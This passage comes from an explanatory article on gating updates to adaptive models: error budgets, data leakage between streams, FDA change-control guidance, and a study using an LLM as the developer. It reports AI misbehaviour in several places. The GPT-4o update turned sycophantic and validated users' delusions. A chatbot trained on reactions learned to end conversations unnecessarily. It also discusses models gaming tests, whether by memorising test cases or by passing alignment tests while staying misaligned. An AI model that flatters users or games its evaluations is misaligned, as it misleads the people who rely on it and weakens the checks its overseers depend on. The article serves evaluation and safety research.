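3. They simulate new studies in every scenario. The drugs in these studies are never equivalent, so every claim of equivalence is false.
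4. They run the candidate and a fixed standard analysis on the same studies and calculate an upper confidence limit for the candidate's rate of false claims in each scenario.
5. They promote the candidate only if this limit is at most 4.52% in every scenario. Otherwise the incumbent stays.

The threshold is below 5% to leave room for the gate's own mistakes. With a probability of up to 0.5%, the gate has at some point promoted a bad version, which in the worst case makes a false claim every time. Otherwise, false claims occur at most 4.52% of the time. The chance of a false claim in any one study is therefore at most

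$$0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.0452 \approx 0.05.$$

Sun and colleagues reserve 0.1% of the 0.5% budget for possible errors in measuring the standard analysis. The updates share the remaining 0.4% according to the $1/r^2$ rule, so the first gets 0.24% and the tenth 0.0024%. A failed candidate uses up its share too, since developers could otherwise resubmit at the same level until something passed by luck. The testers don't divide a share among the scenarios, because an inadequate candidate exceeds the threshold in at least one particular scenario and can pass only if the limit for that scenario is wrong. For the same reason, they don't divide it among comparisons with several old versions.

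The testers simulate new studies for each candidate after freezing it, because developers could tailor it to studies they had already seen. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme case, a version that contains a copy of every stored test study. If a study matches one of these copies, the version returns the answer that the standard analysis would give. For any other study, it returns a finding of equivalence. This version passes the stored test whenever the standard analysis would, but its finding is false in every new study of drugs that are not equivalent.

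Comparing a candidate with the standard analysis on the same simulated studies requires fewer simulations than testing the candidate alone, as in paired tests of two models. If the standard analysis makes false claims 4% of the time and the candidate never adds any, the testers need 1,414 simulated studies per scenario for the first update and 4,050 for the thousandth. Without the comparison, the first update would need about 28,000. Because the standard analysis never changes, comparing every candidate with it also prevents small increases in the error rate from building up from version to version.

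Some updates need no test and use none of the budget. If an update only makes the model refer more studies to a human, the model cannot make more false claims on its own. If software restricts the language model to a fixed set of analyses, testers can evaluate a rule that claims equivalence whenever any of those analyses would. Developers may then replace the language model or edit its instructions without another test, because no choice among the permitted analyses can produce more false claims than this rule. Testers must evaluate the permitted analyses together, however. In one example, two tests each made false claims about 5% of the time, but using the second whenever the first found no equivalence raised the rate to 5.87%.

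### Two analysts that kept changing

Sun and colleagues tried the procedure on the bioequivalence analyst and on another that decides whether an online shop should launch a new feature. The second uses an A/B test, in which some users get the new feature and others don't. It makes a false claim when it decides in favor of launching a feature that does not increase the share of users who buy something.

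The language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed one update in each of ten rounds. It could change a setting or write a new decision rule, and its instructions were to make the analyst more useful. The researchers ran each of five methods 20 times from the same cautious starting version:

- *No validation* promotes every update that works.
- The *static benchmark* uses one stored set of simulated studies to test every update, at a fixed 95% confidence level.
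- The *improvement test* promotes an update if it has demonstrably more power, meaning that it recognises more equivalent drugs or launches more effective features.
- *Learn then Test* checks a fixed list of configurations before the first round and permits only those that pass.
- *Continual validation* follows the steps above.

Afterwards, the researchers measured the promoted versions on separate simulations. They also ran the same developer with an ideal gate, which used nearly exact values of each version's true error rate and promoted an update only if it was valid and had more power. The table gives each method's final power as a percentage of the ideal gate's.

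| Method | Bioequivalence: runs with a version above 5% | Highest rate of false claims | Power | A/B tests: runs with a version above 5% | Highest rate of false claims | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No validation | 20 of 20 | 9.8% | 129% | 12 of 20 | 18.3% | 107% |
| Static benchmark | 4 of 20 | 6.0% | 90% | 0 of 20 | 4.4% | 98% |
| Improvement test | 20 of 20 | 9.8% | 134% | 19 of 20 | 81.7% | 255% |
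| Learn then Test | 0 of 20 | 4.5% | 52% | 0 of 20 | 4.3% | 80% |
| Continual validation | 0 of 20 | 4.5% | 82% | 0 of 20 | 4.4% | 96% |

The improvement test did worst because a more permissive analyst makes more correct claims as well as more false ones. The most permissive analyst checked the A/B test every day, looked at three measures and several groups of users, and launched the feature as soon as anything looked good. This analyst had more than twice the power of the ideal gate's analyst but launched useless features 82% of the time. A gate that measures only what the developers are trying to increase doesn't protect against these false claims.

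Under continual validation, the developer also proposed daily checks in one run, but the gate rejected them because the upper limit on their false-launch rate was 17%. The developer then wrote a rule that allowed an early launch only if the p-value was below 0.0004 and a last-day launch only if it was below 0.0414. This version passed, and after another small change, the final version had an actual false-launch rate of 4.3%.

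None of the 20 runs failed, but the gate's true failure rate could still be as high as 16%, so the claim that it is at most 0.5% depends on the proof. The runs do show that the procedure allows progress. In the A/B tests, it refused 30 of 200 updates, 28 of which were above the threshold. In the bioequivalence example, it refused 81 of 198, of which 62 were above the threshold and 19 were too close to it to classify.

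The comparison with the static benchmark also provides little evidence about the danger of reusing test data. In the bioequivalence example, the static benchmark failed only in scenarios missing from its stored set. These involved drugs with variability close to 30%, the point at which European regulators switch to wider limits. Continual validation had added such scenarios when the updates required them. In the A/B tests, the stored set covered the relevant scenarios, and the static benchmark did slightly better than continual validation. That is unsurprising after only ten rounds with 500,000 simulated studies per scenario. New data should have an advantage in longer series or when developers can read the stored studies.

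### What the simulations have to cover

The paper by Sun and colleagues is a preprint from October 2026. Anthropic, which makes the model that acted as the developer, helped fund it. Two open-weight models in the same role gave similar results in the bioequivalence example, and no version exceeded 5% under continual validation.

The guarantee covers only the scenarios that the testers simulate, and it assumes that real studies resemble them and that the analyst cannot tell real studies from simulated ones. Sun and colleagues checked the promoted bioequivalence versions in 690 other scenarios. The rate of false claims exceeded 5% in at most 24 of them, and the highest rate was 5.8%. In every scenario where the rate exceeded 5%, volunteers had dropped out because of their early results. The original scenarios did not include that kind of dropout.

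A developer who knows the scenarios can also exploit the gaps between them. The original list used studies with 24, 36 or 48 volunteers. The researchers wrote four updates that left the analysis unchanged at those sizes but relaxed it at others, then submitted each in three runs. Continual validation promoted all 12 submissions, and false claims reached 9.8% at the untested sizes. When the testers also drew random scenarios after each freeze, they refused all 12. Random scenarios can only reveal problems within the range the testers draw from. Dropout that depended on early results was outside that range, and false claims still reached 6.5% there.

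The guarantee does not cover power. Like Baseline, continual validation compares every candidate with a fixed standard, so it can promote a version that recognises fewer equivalent drugs than its predecessor. Testers can add a test for improvement without weakening the guarantee, but a candidate then has to pass both tests.

The procedure also needs an almost unlimited supply of new test data. In the bioequivalence example, each update required about 447 million simulated studies, which took a median of 18 minutes on one graphics processor because the testers ran only the analyst's decision rule, without the language model. Running the full agent on the 500,000 studies of a single scenario would have cost about $750,000. The testers checked separately whether the full agent followed the rule, and it did in all 14 cases.

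For the hospital alarm, the testers would need simulated patients whose records look real and are related to deterioration as they are in real patients. A simulator that accurate would already contain what the alarm is supposed to learn. The hospital can still freeze its candidates, use new patients and keep an error budget, but each reduction in the error rate requires more labelled cases.

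## What has to be kept apart, and how data leaks between streams

An error budget limits false approvals only if the test cases are independent of the candidate. Putting different rows of a table into different streams does not ensure this, because two rows may describe the same patient, event or week. A model fitted to one row then has an advantage on the other.

### Rows that share a source

Suppose the hospital's 400 validation cases were ten readings each from 40 patients. The score would still be right on average, but it would be much less precise than a score on 400 patients. Let $m$ be the number of readings per patient, and let $r$ be the correlation between the model's results on two readings from the same patient. The variance of the score then grows by a factor of

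$$1+(m-1)\,r.$$

With ten readings and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, and the standard error rises from 2 points to 4.7. Testers can make up for this by adding patients. But if the developers have other readings from the same patients, the score will be too high on average, however many patients are tested.

The hospital takes one case per patient each month, but a patient treated in January may be back in February. Suppose a quarter of February's validation cases come from people whose earlier stays the developers used to fit the candidate, and the candidate gets 95% of those cases right and 80% of the others. It would then score 83.75%, almost 4 points more than it would on new patients. The developers fitted the incumbent to fewer of these people, so the error doesn't cancel out when the testers compare the two versions.

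The clerk should therefore allocate people instead of cases, and assign any returning patient whose records the developers already hold to the developers. This leaves the validation stream short of chronically ill patients, who return most often. Alternatively, the testers can score returning patients separately and weight them by their share of the ward's patients. The combined score is a fair forecast of the alarm's performance on this ward, where it will be used on some of the patients it was fitted to, but not at another hospital.

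Matching patient numbers doesn't find every duplicate. In a company's help desk, a single outage can produce 300 nearly identical requests from 300 users, and a random split puts some of them in every stream. Deleting exact copies misses the requests that users worded differently. The clerk has to group the requests by event or similarity, then assign each group to a single stream. Developers who enlarge their data with altered copies, such as rotated images, likewise have to split the originals before making the copies.

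Cases from one site also reflect local habits. Suppose doctors on one ward measure lactate only when they are already worried about a patient. The mere presence of a lactate result then predicts deterioration, and a model can learn to rely on it. Doing so will improve the model's score on test cases from the same ward, but would cause false alarms on a ward that measures lactate in everyone.

### Cases from the future

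A model can also perform better in testing than it will in use because its inputs include information that won't be available when it makes its prediction. If the alarm's data include a blood test that doctors ordered after the patient collapsed, the alarm will score very well in all three streams and fail on the ward. Keeping each patient's data in a single stream doesn't prevent this, so the developers have to check when each value became available.

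The hospital's routine has a milder form of the problem. The clerk divides each month's cases at random, so the testers score January's candidate on patients from the same weeks as its newest fitting data. If a wave of influenza in those weeks changed what a fast pulse indicates, the candidate has been fitted to that change and version 1 has not. The candidate may really be better on January's patients, but it goes into service in February, when the advantage may not hold.

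A stricter routine freezes the candidate first and collects the validation cases afterwards. The gate for crypto forecasts does this by waiting for outcomes later than the training data. If the clerk gave the testers the first 400 cases after each freeze, promotion would come about a week later.

### Labels and outcomes that the model has changed

Suppose the reviewers, short of time, copy the incumbent's answer as the label for 20% of the validation cases, picked at random. The incumbent is truly 80% accurate, the candidate is 82% accurate, and they disagree on 11% of patients. The incumbent gets all the copied cases right, so it scores 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 80 = 84%. The candidate gets a copied case right only when it agrees with the incumbent, so it scores 0.2 × 89 + 0.8 × 82 = 83.4%, which is lower than the incumbent's score even though the candidate is the better model. Relatedly, the FDA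 asks device makers whether errors in the labels are independent of the device's errors or tend to coincide with them.

Careful reviewers can't fully solve the problem, because the alarm also changes what happens to patients. For example, among 100 patients who would deteriorate without help, the incumbent and the candidate would each raise an alarm for 80. Only the incumbent is in service, and nurses who respond to its alarms prevent half of the deteriorations it predicts.

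| Which version raises an alarm | Patients who would deteriorate without help | Deteriorations that actually happen |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 30 |
| Only the incumbent | 20 | 10 |
| Only the candidate | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

If the reviewers label only what happened, the incumbent caught 40 of 60 deteriorations (67%) and the candidate caught 50 of 60 (83%), even though their true sensitivity is the same. After the hospital promotes the candidate, nurses respond to its alarms, and the old version begins to look better. A gate that used these labels could swap the two versions back and forth indefinitely.

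New patients don't remove this bias, because the incumbent influences the outcomes in all three streams. Running the candidate in shadow mode doesn't remove it either, because the incumbent's alarms still sound. The hospital could withhold some alarms at random, though few doctors would accept this for an alarm that works, or it could collect cases on a ward that doesn't have the alarm yet. Otherwise, the hospital has to rely on reviewers who can tell from the notes that a nurse prevented a deterioration.

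### What people learn from test results

If the hospital reused its validation cases, a developer who read that the alarm had missed three dialysis patients could add a rule for dialysis and catch those three in the next test. The rule may be good, but catching the patients it was based on is no evidence that it works for others. A tester who mentions to the developer in conversation that the candidate was weak on dialysis patients reveals much the same information, and no access log will show it.

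The gate's rule must also be independent of the results. Suppose the hospital sets a p-value limit of 5%, then raises it to 10% because a candidate came in at 8%. A candidate at 4% would have passed anyway, so the real limit is 10%, and twice as many worthless candidates pass as the hospital believes. Choosing the measure after seeing the results has a similar effect. If the hospital accepts a significant gain on either of two unrelated measures, each tested at 5%, a worthless candidate passes 9.75% of the time.

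The alarm threshold, the level of risk at which the model alerts a nurse, is part of the candidate. If testers try five thresholds on the validation cases and keep the best one, they have picked the best of five candidates, and its score on those cases is biased upward.

### The FDA's guidance on planned changes

Medical device manufacturers in the United States generally need new authorisation for a significant change to a product. The FDA also lets them submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes they intend to make, how they will test them and what result counts as a pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, they can make any change that follows it without applying again.

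The December 2024 text of the FDA's guidance sorts data by use. Manufacturers use *training data* to set the model's weights and *tuning data* to compare a small number of trained models, for example with different settings. The agency counts this comparison as part of training. *Test data*, used to measure the trained model's performance, should be independent of the training and tuning data and should generally come from several sites that supplied neither. Training and tuning data together correspond to the adaptation stream, and test data to the validation stream. The definitions include no equivalent of the audit stream, and the manufacturer itself plans how to monitor the device after release.

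The recommendation on sites suits a product meant for many hospitals. The same guidance allows local changes, which adapt a device to one clinic or even one patient. Testing at other sites wouldn't show whether such a change helps the clinic it was made for, so the manufacturer would need to test it on new patients from that clinic.

The guidance defines sequestration in two ways. In the main text, it means that the test set is "a unique data set" compared with the training and tuning data. A manufacturer could satisfy that wording with new records from the same patients, or with a test set on which its developers review the model's failures every month. Under the appendix's stricter definition, manufacturers have no access to the test set "for the purpose of AI-DSF development" (an AI-DSF is a device function that runs on an AI model). Because this restricts only the purpose of access, the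 same company may still hold the test data and run the test, as long as it can show how it keeps its developers out.

The FDA therefore asks manufacturers how they will protect the test set from the start of data collection, how they will keep it sequestered while developers retrain the model, and what controls will prevent unauthorised access or stop anyone from adding or deleting cases to change the result. The agency accepts that manufacturers may use the same test data several times, but asks what will stop them from "learning substantial information about the test data set and results". It leaves the method to manufacturers, who could report only pass or fail and correct for the number of tests.

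For each change, the FDA recommends comparing the new version with both the original device and the last modified one. The comparison with the original guards against bio-creep, but a version can pass both comparisons and still be worse than an intermediate version by more than the allowed margin. Suppose the margin is 4 points, and sensitivity starts at 85%, rises to 91% in the second version and falls to 88% in the third. A fourth version with 85% passes both comparisons because it equals the original and is 3 points below the third, yet it is 6 points below the second. The stricter policies of Feng, Emerson and Simon, which compare a candidate with every approved version, would reject it.

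If a version misses the pass mark and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the plan should commit the manufacturer to recording the failure and leaving the change out. But if an analysis finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, the manufacturer may test again. This is reasonable if, say, a broken data feed garbled the inputs, but it also gives manufacturers a motive to find such a cause. A frozen model normally gives the same answers to the same cases, so a second test can turn out differently only if something has changed. If the cases are new, a worthless candidate gets a second chance to pass by luck, which raises its probability of passing at least once from 5% to 9.75%. If the manufacturer has changed the model after studying the failures, the old cases are no longer independent of it. The passage on repeat tests doesn't make clear which data the manufacturer should use.

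One of the guidance's hypothetical examples is close to the hospital alarm. A manufacturer plans to retrain an intensive-care monitor to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a set margin of the original's. In one scenario, the retrained version does what the plan requires, and the manufacturer may release it. In another, the manufacturer notices during testing that the new version can also predict instability before it begins. The plan contained no method for testing such predictions, so the manufacturer cannot advertise this ability under the plan and has to make a new submission. This requirement stops it from turning an unexpected test result into a claim that the test was not designed to check.

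### The reissue of August 2025

The FDA's recommendations are not binding, and the agency explains that "should" means suggested, not required. An authorised plan has more force, because a manufacturer that departs from it loses the exemption and may have to apply for the change.

The FDA issued the guidance as final in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025, on the 18th according to the National Law Review. The agency's page for the new version doesn't list any changes. The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025), a trade newsletter, reported one change, the removal of references to Biden-era AI policy.

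The December text contained several such references. It took its definitions of AI and machine learning from a 2023 executive order, and an official explained in the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that the agency had added these terms to match the order. The text also cited the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, once as background and once in a footnote on which groups of patients the data should represent. None of these references concerns sequestration, repeated testing or failed tests, so if the newsletter's account is complete, the recommendations on those subjects are unchanged. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) still cited the August 2025 version as the final guidance and described its recommendations as nonbinding.

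### Scoring each case before training on it

Some models learn from every new case, which seems to leave none for a validation stream. The FDA's webinar confirmed that the guidance applies to devices that update themselves automatically, and the written text suggests limiting how far such updates can go.

*Prequential evaluation*, a contraction of "predictive" and "sequential", separates the two uses by time. When a case arrives, the current version makes its prediction, the testers score it, and only then does the model train on the case. After $n$ cases, the score is

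$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the version that existed before case $t$ got it right, and 0 otherwise. No version takes a test on a case it has trained on. If each new case is an independent draw from the population, the score estimates the average accuracy of all the versions along the way, with a standard error of at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or 1.6 points for 1,000 cases.

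That average describes the updating method better than it describes the version now in service. If the model's accuracy climbs steadily from 70% to 90% over 1,000 cases, the prequential score is about 80%, which understates the current version's accuracy. Overstating it is more dangerous. If the model is 85% accurate for 950 cases and a bad update then lowers its accuracy to 60%, the score after 1,000 cases is still almost 84%. Accuracy on the last 50 cases is a better guide to the current version, but its standard error is about 7 points.

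Testing the model on each case before training on it protects the score only if the cases are unrelated. If the help desk's model trains on the first request about an outage and then scores well on the next 299, it has mostly answered the same easy question repeatedly. Labels must also become available only when they would in practice. An alarm that predicts twelve hours ahead can't train on a case until those hours have passed, so a simulation that supplies the outcome immediately gives it information it would not have on the ward. And if developers run six learning methods through the same cases and keep the one with the best prequential score, that score is subject to the winner's curse.

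For a promotion gate, the testers can work in batches. They freeze the candidate and the incumbent, score both on the next 400 cases, decide whether to promote the candidate, and only then release those cases for training. Unlike a prequential score, the result describes two fixed versions. The hospital also trains on validation cases only after the test, but it divides each month's cases at random, so its validation cases come from the same weeks as the candidate's newest training data.

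### Refitting after the gate

Once a candidate has passed, its developers may want to refit it with the same settings on all the data, including the validation cases. Machine-learning practitioners often do this after cross-validation, with good reason, since more data usually help and the test has shown that the settings work. But the version that goes into service then has untested weights, and no validation cases remain for testing them.

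Suppose that 400 extra cases improve the hospital's alarm by 0.8 points on average, and that random starting weights make the accuracy of each fit vary with a standard deviation of one point. The difference between two fits then has a standard deviation of 1.41 points, so the refitted version is worse than the tested one about 29% of the time. The real risk is probably higher, because a candidate that passed a strict gate is more likely than average to have come from a lucky fit, while a refit is no more likely than average to be lucky. A mistake in the extra data, such as a batch of reversed labels, could do far more damage.

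It is safer to promote exactly the version that passed and make the refit the next candidate, although this delays the benefit of the extra cases by one round. The FDA recommends that manufacturers show that the modified device itself meets its specification, which supports this approach because a refitted model is, in that sense, a different device.

If waiting would cause problems, testers can run the refitted version and the tested version side by side on new, unlabelled cases, as in the label-free stage of Balachandran's procedure. If the two almost never disagree, their accuracy must be nearly the same. Testers can't use the old validation cases for this check, because the refitted version was trained on them. A version refitted on 40% more data will often disagree with the tested version too frequently to pass, and then it needs a full test.

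### When a test set is too old, or no longer secret

A fixed test set measures accuracy on the patients it came from. Suppose a new treatment guideline changes the care of some patients, who now make up 30% of the ward. One candidate model is right on 85% of patients under the old care and 75% under the new. Another is right on 84% and 82%. On a test set from before the guideline, the first candidate scores one point higher. On the current ward, it gets 82.0% right and the second gets 83.4%. Sequestering the test set can't prevent this error, because it comes from the change in care and not from leaked data.

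The FDA asks manufacturers how they will add newer data or replace older data so that results represent current patients and care, and what criteria they have for removing obsolete data. But scores from a new test set aren't directly comparable with scores from the old one. If version 4 scored 86% on the old set and version 5 scores 83% on the new one, the new set may be harder. Testers have to rerun the older versions on the new cases, including the original device if they use it as a fixed standard, so they need to keep working copies of those versions and the software that prepares their inputs.

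Testers can also replace the validation set gradually. If the hospital kept 400 cases and replaced the oldest 100 each month, no case would be in use for more than four months. The hospital would label a quarter as many validation cases as it does now, but each test would reuse 300 cases from the previous one, so the testers would have to correct for adaptive reuse.

A retired test set is useful for training, but once developers have fitted a version to it, they can no longer use it to test that version or any of its descendants. A descendant may start from that version's weights or learn from its answers without ever loading the old test set. Suppose version 5 is trained on the retired set, and version 6 starts from version 5's weights but trains only on new cases. Version 6 may still do better on the old set than on new patients, because it inherited what version 5 learned.

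The same release can spoil a comparison with the original device. Version 6 has an unfair advantage because it trained indirectly on the retired cases and the original never did. Starting again from random weights removes the fit inherited from earlier versions, but the developers may already have read the cases and chosen settings that suit them. The FDA wants a plan to explain how all the data for training, tuning and testing the first version relate to the data for every later one. With that record, a tester can trace the earlier versions a candidate was built from and rule out any test set already used for one of them.

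### Two gates built in 2026

*SoftModel* (Xie, 2026) presents a small neural network that can add units and connections while in service. The network learns and grows in a *working state*, while a separate *committed version* serves users. The working state replaces the committed version only if it scores strictly higher on the newest part of a stream of labelled cases that Xie keeps out of all training. This keeps the test cases separate from the store of past experience from which the model can rebuild itself. Using the newest cases also protects against a stale test set.

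Separate data alone don't make the decision reliable. Xie writes that the committed model never adopts a change that scored below the incumbent on the evidence then available, which is more accurate than Xie's other claim that it "can only improve or stay". Scoring higher is a weak requirement on a small sample. On 400 cases with 44 disagreements, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would score strictly higher about 44% of the time, and one two points worse would score strictly higher about one time in 12. The worse candidate would almost never pass the hospital's 5% test.

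The system also makes proposals freely and uses the gate to select among them, because Xie found that the value of added capacity could not be observed before adoption in the settings where it was measured. If ten proposals, each as good as the incumbent, came up before new labelled cases arrived, all eleven models would face the same test, and the incumbent would come first only about one time in 11. Xie claims safety only for operators who are careless but honest, yet an honest operator could cause this problem by making many proposals. A required margin and an error budget would address it without changing the network.

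A gate that uses only the newest cases can also miss what a model has forgotten. If the hospital tested an update in July, the validation cases might include hardly any influenza patients, and a candidate that had forgotten how to handle them could pass. The thermal-hydraulic system mentioned earlier, which updates fast substitutes for simulations of heat and fluid flow, gates its candidates on both recent data and replayed older cases, which can reveal such forgetting.

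That check is independent only if the candidate hasn't trained on the replayed cases. Continual learners often replay old cases during training to prevent forgetting. If the gate draws from the same collection, a candidate can pass by remembering the stored cases while it gets worse on similar ones. Recent cases have the same weakness if they prompted the update and the developers then fitted the candidate to them. Data sets with different names can share cases, so testers have to compare the case numbers in the gate with those in the candidate's training record, and check for related cases too.

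A gate could combine the strengths of both designs by testing on recent cases and on an archive of older ones, with both kept out of training from the day they were collected. Developers can see the recent cases after each decision. The archive has to be withheld from them for later decisions, so it would need the corrections for repeated use.

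## When separate data share the same measure

Suppose the hospital adds a button to its alarm so that nurses can rate each alert as helpful or unhelpful, and the developers start training the model to earn helpful ratings. The testers freeze each candidate, try it on new patients, and promote it if nurses rate a larger share of its alerts as helpful. This gate can promote a worse alarm even though the new patients have no connection with the training data.

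Suppose nurses rate 90% of alerts as helpful when they were already worried about the patient, but only 60% when the patient looked fine, because the alert seems doubtful at the time. Version 2 alerts them to 60 patients they were worried about and 40 who looked fine but were deteriorating. They rate 54 + 24 = 78 of these 100 alerts as helpful, or 78%. The candidate has learned to concentrate on patients the nurses are already worried about, so it raises 80 alerts about them and only 10 about the others. The nurses rate 72 + 6 = 78 of these 90 alerts as helpful, or 87%, and the candidate passes. But they would have gone to the patients they were worried about anyway, and the candidate has dropped 30 of the 40 alerts that gave them new information.

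Testing on more patients would only make the testers surer of the wrong answer. The earlier formula for a candidate's score had two parts, its true accuracy and a sampling error. An imperfect measure adds a third:

$$S_k = q_k + b_k + e_k.$$

Here $q_k$ is how well candidate $k$ does what the hospital wants, $b_k$ is the measure's bias in the candidate's favour, and $e_k$ is the sampling error. On new cases, $e_k$ averages zero, but $b_k$ recurs in every new sample because nurses rate the new patients by the same habits. A bias that is equal for all candidates cancels out when the testers compare them with the incumbent, but a bias that training has increased does harm.

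A gate needs both independent cases and independent measures. Two tests use *independent cases* if a candidate's luck on one doesn't carry over to the other. They use *independent measures* if a bad candidate that passes one is no more likely than other bad candidates to pass the other.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a large test that used new cases but the same measure that training had targeted. Researchers trained a chatbot partly on predictions of whether users would leave a "Love" reaction on its messages. They then randomly assigned users to a baseline, moderately optimised or aggressively optimised version, and ran at least a million prompts through each. Versions trained with more weight on the predicted reactions received more Love reactions from users. But the aggressive version had also begun to end conversations unnecessarily. A gate that counted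 only Love reactions would have chosen that version, and testing it on more new users would not have changed the result.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how the update got through its tests.

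OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes to the model's use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in its early assessment OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User ratings had probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

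| Check before release | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | The testers' own judgement | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
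| Sycophancy test | Nothing, because the release process did not include one | None |

The A/B test used new conversations, but one of its measures was the thumbs rating that the developers had just added to the reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-up from some users should earn more from others too, whether or not its answers have improved. The test's other measures differed from the new reward, but a user who enjoys flattery may well prefer the flattering answer and come back for more. The offline tests failed because none of them measured sycophancy in enough depth.

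In OpenAI's account, only some of the expert testers had doubts. The company apparently had no preset rule for how much those doubts should count, so it had to decide after seeing the results whether a subjective impression should stop an update with good numbers. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article republished under that title in Khaleej Times, reports that four employees said users in the A/B tests preferred a version known as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of the article, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management put engagement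 first. According to OpenAI, hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The New York Times describes a clearer warning than OpenAI does, but in both accounts, people who had used the model for a while were less satisfied than the measurements suggested.

The Decoder adds that the restored version also had problems with sycophancy, so a gate that only required the new version to be no more sycophantic than the incumbent would have set a low standard.

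In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced further tests graded by language models, including one for unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

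The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI also trained on the measure it had lacked, scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether the scorer used in training also graded these results. If it did, the A/B tests used new conversations but not an independent measure, so they can't show whether the model became less sycophantic or learned what the scorer misses.

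### Training against a test or keeping it for the gate

Developers with a good test can use it as a reward or save it for the gate. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, debated this choice in 2025. One side argued from an example in which 10% of the available training ideas produce an aligned model and the rest produce a misaligned one. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The developers train a model with a random idea, test it, and if it fails, discard it and try another idea.

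Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned ones, 90 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18% of models pass, the developers need between five and six attempts on average to get one that passes.

Suppose they instead use the test in training, as a penalty for failing, and a small change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make it pass. Training will probably find that change, because it is much smaller than the change needed to give the model different aims. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%. This 10% is a prediction about how training behaves, whereas the 50% follows from the assumptions.

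The argument holds only if the test is reasonably good and ideas sometimes work. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned. The argument's proponent conceded this limitation. Adding a second test like the one in the first example would raise the chance from 50% to 90% if the two tests' measures were independent, although the developers would then need about 11 attempts. If the second test applied the first test's measure to new cases, the same misaligned models would pass both and the chance would stay at 50%.

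A more serious objection is that ideas are likely to fail together, because they come from people who read the same papers and train similar models on similar data. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. If the first model passes, there is still a 50% chance that it is aligned. But a failure is evidence that none of the ideas work, so if the first model fails and the second passes, the chance is only 10%. After two failures and a pass, it is 1.2%. Developers who keep trying until a model passes will always end up with one, and on average it will be aligned only 10% of the time, the same as without testing. The record of any pass should therefore include the number of failed attempts before it.

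A published reply disputed the claim that keeping a test out of training is always better. It used Bayes' rule in terms of odds. If $A$ means that a model is aligned and $T$ that it passes, then

$$\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(\text{not }A\mid T)}=\frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(T\mid \text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}.$$

Training on a test usually lowers the first factor on the right, how well the test distinguishes the two kinds of model. It may also raise the second, the odds that the model is aligned to begin with. The outcome depends on which effect is larger, as these invented figures show.

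| Use of the test | Aligned before testing | Aligned models pass more often by a factor of | Aligned among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept out of training | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Trained on; models learn only to pass | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Trained on; some models improve | 30% | 1 | 30% |
| Trained on; some improve and the test keeps part of its value | 30% | 3 | 56% |
| Trained on; most models improve | 60% | 1 | 60% |

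Cost matters too, because a developer who can afford only one large training run and must use the result can't discard five models. For that developer, the third row is better than the first, because without retries a model trained without the test has only a 10% chance of being aligned. The reply also suggests using good tests on cheap trial runs to decide which ideas to abandon, instead of drawing repeatedly from the same list. A test may also be useful in training early on, while the model is too weak to find a way around it.

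Neither side's numbers come from real models, so we can't use them to decide what to do about a particular test. That decision depends on whether passing the test is much easier than having the property it is meant to detect. Training against sycophancy is sensible if it removes most of the flattery and the developers keep some other measure of sycophancy for the gate.

### When repeated rejection becomes optimisation

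The 50% in the first example also assumes that the developers pick each idea without regard to earlier results and accept the first model that passes. Real developers look at the scores, work on whatever scored well and choose the model with the highest score. Their search then adapts to the measure, even if no test score enters a training objective.

Suppose that candidates' real quality and the measure's bias in their favour each have a standard deviation of one point and are unrelated, and that the test has enough cases to make sampling error negligible. The best-scoring of 20 independent candidates then scores about 2.6 points above average, of which 1.3 points are quality and 1.3 are bias. It scores the same on entirely new cases, because new cases remove the winner's curse due to sampling error but not the bias in the measure.

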